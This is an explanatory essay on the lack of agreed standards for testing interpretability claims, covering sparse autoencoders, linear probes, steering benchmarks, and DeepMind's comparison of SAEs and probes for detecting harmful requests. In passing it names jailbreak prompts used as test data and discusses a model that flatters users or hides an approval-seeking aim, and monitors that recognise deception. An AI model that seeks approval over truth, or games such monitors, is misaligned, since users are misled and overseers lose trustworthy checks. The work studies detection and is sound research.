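# The lack of agreed standards for validating interpretability claims about AI models

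## What interpretability researchers claim, and why the claims are hard to check

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A large language model, the kind of network that runs a chatbot, learns from data. Its developers design the training, but they don't write the steps the trained model follows to answer a question. Interpretability researchers try to recover those steps. They report, for instance, that a certain pattern of numbers inside a model stands for Arabic writing, that a group of components predicts which name comes next in a sentence, or that a model has an aim its developers never intended.

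Researchers have no agreed test for whether an interpretability claim is correct. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and check the hypothesis. It acknowledges that researchers have commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions, and it cites convincing explanations that later turned out to be false.

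### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the old ones. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which are set during training and determine how each layer computes. In Pythia-70M, a small open model popular with researchers, the main list passed from layer to layer, called the residual stream, has 512 numbers for each token.

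A neuron is one position in such a list, at a point where the network treats each position separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU). Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that experimenters can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the recordings are hard to interpret. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a well-known vision model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

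If single neurons don't each represent one property of the input, directions might. A model's activations can be treated as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction is a second arrow, a fixed mixture of neurons, and the length of the first arrow along the second is a single number that might track one property. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis says that models store properties as directions. Sharkey and colleagues report that its strong form, in which every concept has a direction, is false for some models, while the weaker form, in which some concepts do, has a good deal of support.

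Directions could also explain polysemanticity, because a space has more directions than axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features (properties of the input) into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present together, the network stored only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

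Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on also registers at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its neighbours. A network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are on at once, since the nonlinear step that follows can filter out small false readings. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles, which interfere only slightly, grows exponentially with *n*. A layer with a few thousand neurons might therefore carry far more features than neurons, with each neuron taking part in many of them.

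It is unclear how far this describes real language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a neuron that fires for both contexts. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes another proposal, that polysemanticity arises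 by accident from noise and regularization during training. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition, although most of the methods below assume superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find the hidden directions that features may lie along, researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

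Take one activation vector **x**, a list of *d* numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix *E*, adds a list of offsets *b*, and sets negative results to zero:

**h** = ReLU(*E***x** + *b*)

The result **h** is a list of *m* numbers, where *m* is usually larger than *d*. Each number is the activity of one latent, and on any given input most of them should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents that remain:

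**x̂** = *D***h** + *c*

Here *D* is the dictionary. It has one column for each latent, and each column is a direction in the model's activation space; *c* is another list of offsets. The rebuilt vector **x̂** is therefore a sum of dictionary directions, each scaled by the activity of its latent. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this quantity as small as possible over a great many activation vectors:

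loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**h**‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second term is a penalty that adds up the sizes of all the latent activities, ‖**h**‖₁, and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher picks. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) holds every dictionary direction to a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by pairing long directions with tiny activities. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

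Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction error and its L0, the average number of latents active on an input. They also replace **x** with **x̂** in the running model and measure how much worse it predicts text. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, expresses this as (*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H*ᵒ − *H*₀), where *H*ᵒ is the model's normal prediction loss, *H*\* is its loss with **x̂** in place, and *H*₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents that, when inserted into GPT-4, reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

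An SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly and still explain nothing. With unlimited latents, it could assign a separate one to every input it met, which would give it an L0 of 1 and zero error. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard a good trade-off between sparsity and error as necessary but not sufficient. Optimizing for sparsity can also make latents misleading. Every pig is a mammal, so an accurate dictionary would activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent whenever pigs come up. The SAE can activate one fewer latent if it learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs" instead, but a researcher who looks at the second latent will probably label it "mammal" and be wrong about pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe latents for "starts with S" that work on 95 percent of such words and fail on the rest for no apparent reason. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn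 different dictionaries, and the loss doesn't determine which is right.

Researchers often supplement other evidence with an automated interpretability score. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. On average, latents scored well above raw neurons or random directions in the early layers, but the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer. A high score shows that a description fits when a latent is active, but not whether the model uses the latent.

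### Probes, steering, ablation and patching

A linear probe starts with a concept that a human has chosen. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses the standard method, which is to run the model on labelled examples, save the activations at the last token, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates examples where the concept is present from those where it is absent. The test is the probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen. A probe can succeed using information that plays no part in the model's output, so on its own it establishes only a correlation between the activations and the concept.

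The other three techniques interfere with the model as it runs. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the activations, or subtracts it, to see whether behaviour changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, commonly by setting it to zero. Patching replaces that contribution with the value from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" and pasting in activations from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the pasted activations contained information that distinguishes the two countries. The experiment cannot detect information that both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer must be a city. Any intervention may also put the model into a state that no real input would produce, in which case its reaction may reveal little about how it normally works.

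Bricken and colleagues combined several of these methods on a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was highly active. When they ablated the latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also fixed it at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers one to ten, and judged that the altered continuations were consistent with a latent for Arabic. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting point, contained a very similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91. The original latent missed the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", which a different latent covered. The work is careful, but Arabic script is easy to identify from its character codes, and the researchers said they had picked examples that would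 be easy to analyse.

### Four claims of rising strength

On harder subjects, researchers need to be more careful about exactly what they are claiming. For example, a model might agree with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether that is right, even though it answers "Canberra" to anyone who asks without offering an opinion.

The weakest claim is that the user's belief is *present* in the activations. A probe can support this claim by predicting from the activations which city the user favours. That result would surprise few people, since the belief is already in the input text.

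A stronger claim is that the model *uses* this information when it answers. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the direction that the probe found. If the answer changes back to Canberra and unrelated answers stay the same, the result supports the claim. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere.

Researchers also claim that a component has a particular *role*. For example, they might claim that one attention head (a part of the network that moves information between tokens) copies the user's opinion to the place where the answer forms, and that a certain latent then makes agreement more likely. If ablating the head changes the answer, the result is consistent with this claim, but also with the head carrying the topic of the question, or with the ablation damaging the model generally. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*,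 write that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good test score supports one causal account only under assumptions that rule out the others. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions.

The strongest claim is that the model pursues a goal, here the user's approval. Everything claimed so far could also be true of a model that has no goal and only tends to repeat users' opinions back. A model that sought approval might also praise bad poems and play down its own mistakes, and it should stop agreeing with users who have made it plain that they enjoy an argument. Evidence about one head in one kind of question does not show whether the model has such a goal. Sharkey and colleagues similarly expect it to be hard to tell features that merely recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it. They add, reasonably, that an alarm that reacts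 to both could still be useful. That kind of error is tolerable in a monitor, but not in a published claim about a model's aims.

### No answer key

All four claims are harder to judge because researchers have nothing to check them against. A researcher who builds a program to recognise dogs can compare its output with photographs that people have labelled, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Cunningham and colleagues state the problem formally. They suppose that each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown directions, and they want a dictionary with an entry close to every one of them. No one can compute how close the dictionary comes, because those directions are what it is supposed to reveal. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for judging whether their SAE was working, found none that satisfied them, and used a mixture of indicators instead,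 which included reading through latents by hand.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first was any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second was any property that humans understand, which would exclude whatever a model might discover before people do. They preferred the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

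Researchers can get around this problem by supplying the list of concepts themselves. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines its ground-truth concepts as pairs of a word and its grammatical position, such as "actor" as a subject, and checks SAE latents against them. This tests whether an SAE finds the concepts people had in mind, but the model may use different ones.

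Another approach is to build artificial data with known features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs on synthetic activations made from 16,384 known directions and tested whether the standard scores rise when an SAE recovers those directions. The score for removing spurious correlations measures how well deleting some latents strips an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. When the test deleted many latents, this score fell as the SAE's true quality rose. On a real model, that score and a related one fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also compared four close variants of one SAE design, and only seven of 34 metrics could reliably tell them apart. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is generally considered insufficient on its own. The results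 undermine the scores, but the synthetic tests cannot show that a real model's activations are sparse sums of directions, because the synthetic activations were built that way.

Some researchers would rather ask whether a method is useful than whether its explanations are true. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs improve understanding, they should beat simpler methods at a task where success is hard to fake. That is a fair demand, and much easier to test. But a method can be useful even if the explanation behind it is false, and a true explanation may not help with the particular task chosen.

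### What would count as agreed evidence

*Consensus-grade evidence* here means evidence whose weight independent researchers agree on before they see which conclusion it supports, much as a court decides how much a DNA match should count before the results come in. Researchers can do this without a list of true features, but they must settle some questions early. The hypothetical claim that a model seeks its users' approval illustrates which ones.

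Researchers would first have to settle which prompts, intervention and measure to use, and how large an effect counts as success. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for choosing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed and nobody can quietly restate it in a weaker form. Psychologists adopted similar practices, including publicly registering their plans, after many findings in their field failed to replicate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) urges interpretability researchers to build their own safeguards.

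They would also need error rates, meaning how often the method indicates an approval-seeking aim that isn't there and how often it misses a real one. Few interpretability methods come with such figures. The noise in a score can also be large. Chanin reran one version of the spurious-correlation score, which averaged 0.35, on a single unchanged SAE and calculated that two SAEs, each scored once, would have to differ by 0.086 before the gap could be distinguished from noise.

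To check a claim, outsiders would have to repeat the work, which means more than running the same code. *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preregistered study from 2026, varied the defensible choices that go into finding a circuit and measured a flip rate of 0.73 in the results. Standardising the most influential choice removed only 0.14 of that. A second team that makes equally sensible decisions may therefore reach a different answer, even if everyone agrees to standardise one step. Outsiders also need to check the written conclusions. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) re-ran interpretability studies by AI research agents and found one that claimed strong support for a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2 percent.

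Elhage and colleagues thought it important not to commit too early to one definition of a feature. A field that standardises its tests too soon could likewise spend years refining the wrong idea. This is a real danger for general benchmarks, but a smaller one for a single claim, where the parties need only agree on what the model should do if the claim is true and what it should do if it is false.

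For claims about a model's goals, the hardest thing to agree on may be what evidence would refute them. Suppose the claim is that a model aims to please users, and the model contradicts a user who plainly wanted to hear "yes". A sceptic will take this as a refutation. A defender can reply that the model expected honesty to please the user more in the long run. Unless the two have agreed beforehand whether that reply is acceptable, no answer the model gives will settle their dispute.

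## Detecting harmful requests: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by testing whether an interpretability method beats the simplest alternative at a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with sparse autoencoders. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* reports that a linear probe, the simplest alternative, outperformed them at detecting users who ask a chatbot for help with something harmful.

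### Google DeepMind's experiment

The team had expected the probe to do better on prompts that resembled its training data, because training fits a probe directly to labels. They hoped the SAE would do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on raw activations is dense, meaning it gives a weight to each of thousands of numbers, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. For instance, if only the harmless examples include questions, a dense probe may learn to look for question marks. A sparse probe uses one or a few SAE latents. If latents correspond to concepts such as danger or violence, a sparse probe should use only the most relevant ones, and those should still apply when the wording changes.

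The team read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a version of Google's open Gemma model trained for conversation. Harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The team added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some of the harmful prompts. It also wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contains. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted harmful help, whether or not the model refused.

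This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 were out of distribution, meaning they differed systematically from the training set. They came from other collections and used two jailbreaks held out of training, "evil confidant" and a prompt by a jailbreaker known as Pliny. The training set used four others: "AIM", "cocky genius", a role-play set in a coming-of-age show, and a suffix from a study of adversarial attacks. The harmless disguises also differed. Those in the training set were counting words and ignoring an instruction, while those in the out-of-distribution set were repeating a text in capitals and finding synonyms. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder.

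The score was the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. With five or more latents, sparse probes closed most of the gap on familiar prompts, and with about 20 they fitted the training data. But their scores fell more than the dense probe's on out-of-distribution prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

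The SAEs came from a public release, Gemma Scope, and their training data had not included the model's own conversations. This may explain why they did worse than the dense probe. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well, and adding the experiment's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

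The team also trained a dense probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use every active latent, so any loss had to come from the SAE. Compared with a probe on the raw activations, it lost only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 out of distribution. If those figures are AUROC, as elsewhere in the study, the share of out-of-distribution pairs in which the detector ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from at most one in a thousand to about one in twenty. Fine-tuning reduced the out-of-distribution loss only to 0.039. The SAE had evidently discarded information that a detector needs when prompts are unfamiliar.

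One weakness of the experiment is that the dense probe scored 0.999, which left the SAE almost no room to do better. Neel Nanda, a co-author, later told Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, that he would have been happy if the SAE had come a close second, and that the size of the gap suggested it had failed to find the right concepts. That is a fair reading, but the experiment could not test whether SAEs help where ordinary probes struggle.

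### Looking for conditions where probes struggle

Kantamneni and colleagues (ICML 2025) looked for cases where probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) outperform probes trained on raw activations. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and the earlier one, so the two are not fully independent. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether the second half of a text follows from the first. They worked mainly on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared this SAE probe with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

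A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the baselines by luck. To prevent this, the study measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to an existing toolkit, an approach its authors call the "quiver of arrows". The practitioner picks whichever method does best on validation data, and only that method counts on the test data:

gain = AUC(best of baselines and SAE probes) − AUC(best of baselines alone)

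Here AUC means AUROC, both terms use test data, and "best" means best on validation data. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

This was expected, since a better starting point adds little when data is plentiful. So the researchers made the tasks harder in four ways. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, flipped up to half of the training labels, and changed the test inputs of eight tasks, for example by translating them. In the last two conditions the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions, and they often did worse on the changed inputs.

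One task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The best latent, which an automated description labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. The latent does track something, but the label describes it too broadly.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, posted by the study's lead authors as Subhash and Josh, describes several encouraging results that did not hold up. SAE probes seemed to win on noisy data until the researchers stopped choosing methods by their test scores. Letting SAE probes read the whole prompt, by taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens, raised the share of tasks on which they won from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline included a probe that learns which tokens to attend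 to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 percent. An earlier, more hopeful post by Subhash and Josh now opens with a note that the results have become "substantially more negative".

The same weakness may explain why Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, that work used one dataset, and its baseline took the maximum of each raw activation dimension across the prompt. Taking the maximum this way works badly because a single dimension rarely has a meaning of its own.

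SAEs did help find faults in the data. The DeepMind team noticed that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only Alpaca contained questions. It removed this and similar cues before the final comparison. That also improved the data for the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same cues, so the published scores understate what the SAE contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found a punctuation latent that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, since the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. They then found the same cue without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of text and examining the text it scored highest. Kantamneni and Engels still found the SAE much easier to use, and they suspect that the ordinary probe would miss a spurious cue that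 was only the second or third strongest.

The SAE had a clearer success with a latent for ungrammatical text. The latent conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and a majority vote of three language models contradicted a quarter of the labels. An ordinary probe also exposed the bad labels. But on the sentences whose labels the vote contradicted, the single latent did considerably better than logistic regression. This makes sense because an SAE learns its latents without labels, so it cannot copy their mistakes. The vote is also imperfect, and human experts had disagreed with only 13 percent of the labels.

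### Other teams' results

Two OpenAI researchers, Tillman and Mossing (2025), reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They tested GPT-4o on detecting harassment, violence and false answers, and on judging the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes that took maxima across the prompt generally beat ordinary last-token probes, though not on sentiment when training data was scarce. When the researchers changed the language or format of the test passages, the SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary probes in two of four comparisons. The researchers also tried asking the model about the passage before probing its activations. This method matched the SAE probes when labels were plentiful and tended to beat them when labels were scarce.

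Their comparison did not include the attention-based probe that had cut the SAEs' win rate in half. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports the same pattern elsewhere, with positive results on Gemma that rest on last-token baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against blaming the whole disagreement on baselines, because the studies also differ in models, data and ways of choosing latents. How the evidence is spread through a prompt probably matters too. The DeepMind team gained little from taking maxima, and suspected that the model already gathers signs of harmful intent at the end of the user's message.

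Goodfire, a company that has built SAE probes for a client, complains that most tests use clean labels and barely change the data between training and testing, which may hide the strengths of SAEs. That complaint fits these two studies poorly, since Kantamneni and colleagues corrupted up to half their labels and DeepMind designed its whole test around unfamiliar prompts. SAEs have done better in vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers on SAE features beat classifiers on the original representations out of distribution, except with ResNet.

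In a follow-up, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that a linear probe may not be able to read every concept a model stores as a direction. Suppose a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a non-linear method that exploits this sparsity needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active concepts, while a linear method needs about 20,000. Many models have around 4,000 dimensions. A good sparse method should therefore beat linear probes on at least some concepts, and the researchers ask why SAEs don't.

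An SAE's encoder guesses the active latents in a single step, using weights fixed during training. The Mila group compared it with an older technique, sparse coding, which solves a small optimisation problem afresh for each input **y**:

minimise over **h**: ½‖**y** − *W***h**‖² + λ‖**h**‖₁

*W* is a dictionary, as in an SAE. In synthetic data with known concepts, the researchers withheld certain combinations of concepts from training and then tested on them. Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 0.97 accurate. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary scored 0.92, against 0.83 for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it failed to learn a good dictionary and did worse than the probe. Running the same optimisation on an SAE's dictionary didn't help, because many of the SAE's directions were wrong.

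The group then repeated the comparison on eight text classification datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.79 percent accuracy, a linear probe 95.62 and an SAE 94.63. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the SAE and the linear probe tied at 92.21, and sparse coding reached 92.38. This reproduces the negative result for SAEs, which did not beat the linear probe on either model. Sparse coding beat it by less than a fifth of a percentage point on both, which perhaps reverses the negative result for sparse dictionaries in general. The test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, so the comparison did not cover the harder task of classifying texts from a different distribution.

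Other work from 2026 found larger gaps. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generated activations from known features and trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes averaged 0.974 on F1, a score that combines missed detections and false alarms, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. On a set of photographs, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports scores of 0.998 for a supervised classifier and 0.897 for the best combination of SAE latents, although the two methods received different supervision.

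### What losing to a probe shows

Several people objected that the comparison was unfair because a probe learns from labels, while an SAE does not. A commenter in the discussion where Marks replied to the DeepMind team argued that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for someone who already has clean labelled examples, while an imperfect SAE can only lose information. The objection is only partly right about the experiments. The SAE learned its dictionary without labels, but the researchers then used labels to choose latents and to fit the weights of the SAE probe. Both methods therefore had a supervised classifier, one using the raw activations and the other using the SAE's version of them.

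For someone with labels, comparing sparse autoencoders with linear probes is the right test, and the probe is the better choice because it takes little compute and is usually at least as accurate. It may also need few labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of balancing the two classes, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05. However, spam is an easy concept, and someone still has to find at least one positive example before training a probe.

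Marks thinks interpretability is mainly valuable when nobody can collect labels that isolate the concept. For example, a model that outputs what it believes and one that outputs what people want to hear may give the same answers on all the available data. He cites a profession classifier that had learned to rely on gender. His team removed the latents that looked related to gender, without needing labelled examples of gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too. Marks took this to mean that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintained that the approach could work where no such shortcut exists. He may be right, but so far such shortcuts have been found fairly often.

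He also doubts that we can learn much about SAEs in particular from these experiments. He argues that even a perfect SAE might lose, because the tests are based on the assumption, which could be false, that a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts. A reader of Subhash and Josh argued similarly that a model may have no single direction for whether one sentence follows from another, at least at the chosen layer, and that a dense probe can still succeed by adding up hundreds of weak clues that a sparse probe has to ignore. The DeepMind team accepts that "harmful intent" may be such a concept, since what counts as harmful depends partly on who writes the labelling rules.

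The limit on the number of latents can't be the whole explanation, because the probe on DeepMind's reconstructions had no such limit and still did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Vague concepts can't be the whole explanation either, because SAEs also trailed in *SynthSAEBench*, where every label corresponds to one real feature. The Mila results suggest that a correct dictionary would have helped with unfamiliar combinations, contrary to what Marks expects. But Mila's synthetic labels, like those in *SynthSAEBench*, each depend on a single concept, and it is unclear whether harmful intent does. Current SAEs are probably faulty, but we can't tell from the size of DeepMind's gap how much of it comes from those faults.

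The score is even weaker evidence of whether the latents are faithful to the model. The commenter who defended SAEs imagined a model with its own concept of "schmarmful" intent, which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. An SAE that captured this concept exactly would score lower than a probe trained on the labels, but it would describe the model more accurately. A probe can also score well without being faithful to the model. DeepMind's dense probe showed that the activations contain information about harmful intent, but not that the model uses the direction the probe found. A higher score for the SAE would not have shown that its latents were faithful either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 ICML paper, found that SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

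Nanda answers that a method justified by its usefulness has to work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. This holds whichever concept the model has. The DeepMind team gave the result as one reason for doing less SAE research, along with failures in steering models and removing knowledge from them.

For the question of truth, the same commenter proposed a better test, which is to predict from the activations partway through a prompt whether the model will refuse. DeepMind deliberately did not base its labels on refusals. If the labels came from the model's own behaviour, an SAE could no longer lose merely because people define harm differently from the model. A dense probe trained on past refusals might well do better on that test too, and SAE researchers could not then attribute the loss to the labels.

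## Steering a model: a negative result and its partial rebuttal

Steering tests a latent against the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how people label harmful requests. If a latent stands for baseball, turning it up should make the model bring up baseball. In 2024, Anthropic turned up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in its language model Claude Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge constantly or to answer as if it were the bridge. The demonstration covered only one latent and didn't compare the SAE with anything simpler. Makelov (2024) made such a comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* and found that SAE latents could perform as well as supervised directions. The task was narrow, though, since the model only had to complete a sentence with the right name.

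### How AxBench scores steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that directly compares methods for steering the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with interventions at two layers of each. Its 500 concepts are labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written descriptions of SAE latents. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have favoured the SAEs.

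In the detection task, a method has to tell which texts contain a concept. Difference of means, which finds a direction by averaging the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't, did very well. SAEs were not competitive, much as in the probing experiments.

In the steering task, the model receives an ordinary instruction while the researchers push its activations towards a concept. A judge, itself a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family, then rates the reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (*C*), follows the instruction (*I*) and reads fluently (*F*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

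score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

The overall score runs from 0 to 2, and a zero on any rating makes it zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which later challenged the benchmark's verdict on SAEs, gives two examples. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" latent turned up, the model was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and gave a guide to Beijing. This answer got 2 for the concept but 0 overall.

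Steering has no effect if it is too weak and produces gibberish if it is too strong, so the benchmark tests several strengths on five instructions and scores the best one on five others.

The rival methods included prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to work the concept into every reply. Others were forms of fine-tuning. LoRA is a cheap one that trains a small update to the model, the product of two thin matrices, and leaves the original weights alone. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the methods scored as follows:

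| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The difference of means is a fairer baseline, and it beat the SAE only narrowly at layer 31. But ReFT-r1, which also uses a single direction, scored 0.401 at that layer, so better directions than the SAE's evidently existed for many of these concepts.

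For the last row, Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to pick the latent that best detected each concept. This improved detection but hardly changed steering. They also cautioned that the automatic labels could be poor. This matters because a wrong label hurts only the SAE. The other methods learn whatever concept the label names, while the SAE has to steer with a latent that may represent something else.

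### Latents that detect and latents that steer

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offered another explanation a few months later. A latent's label usually describes the text that activates it, which may differ from what the latent makes the model write. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model is active on the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes forms of "hair" steered the model well, producing a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

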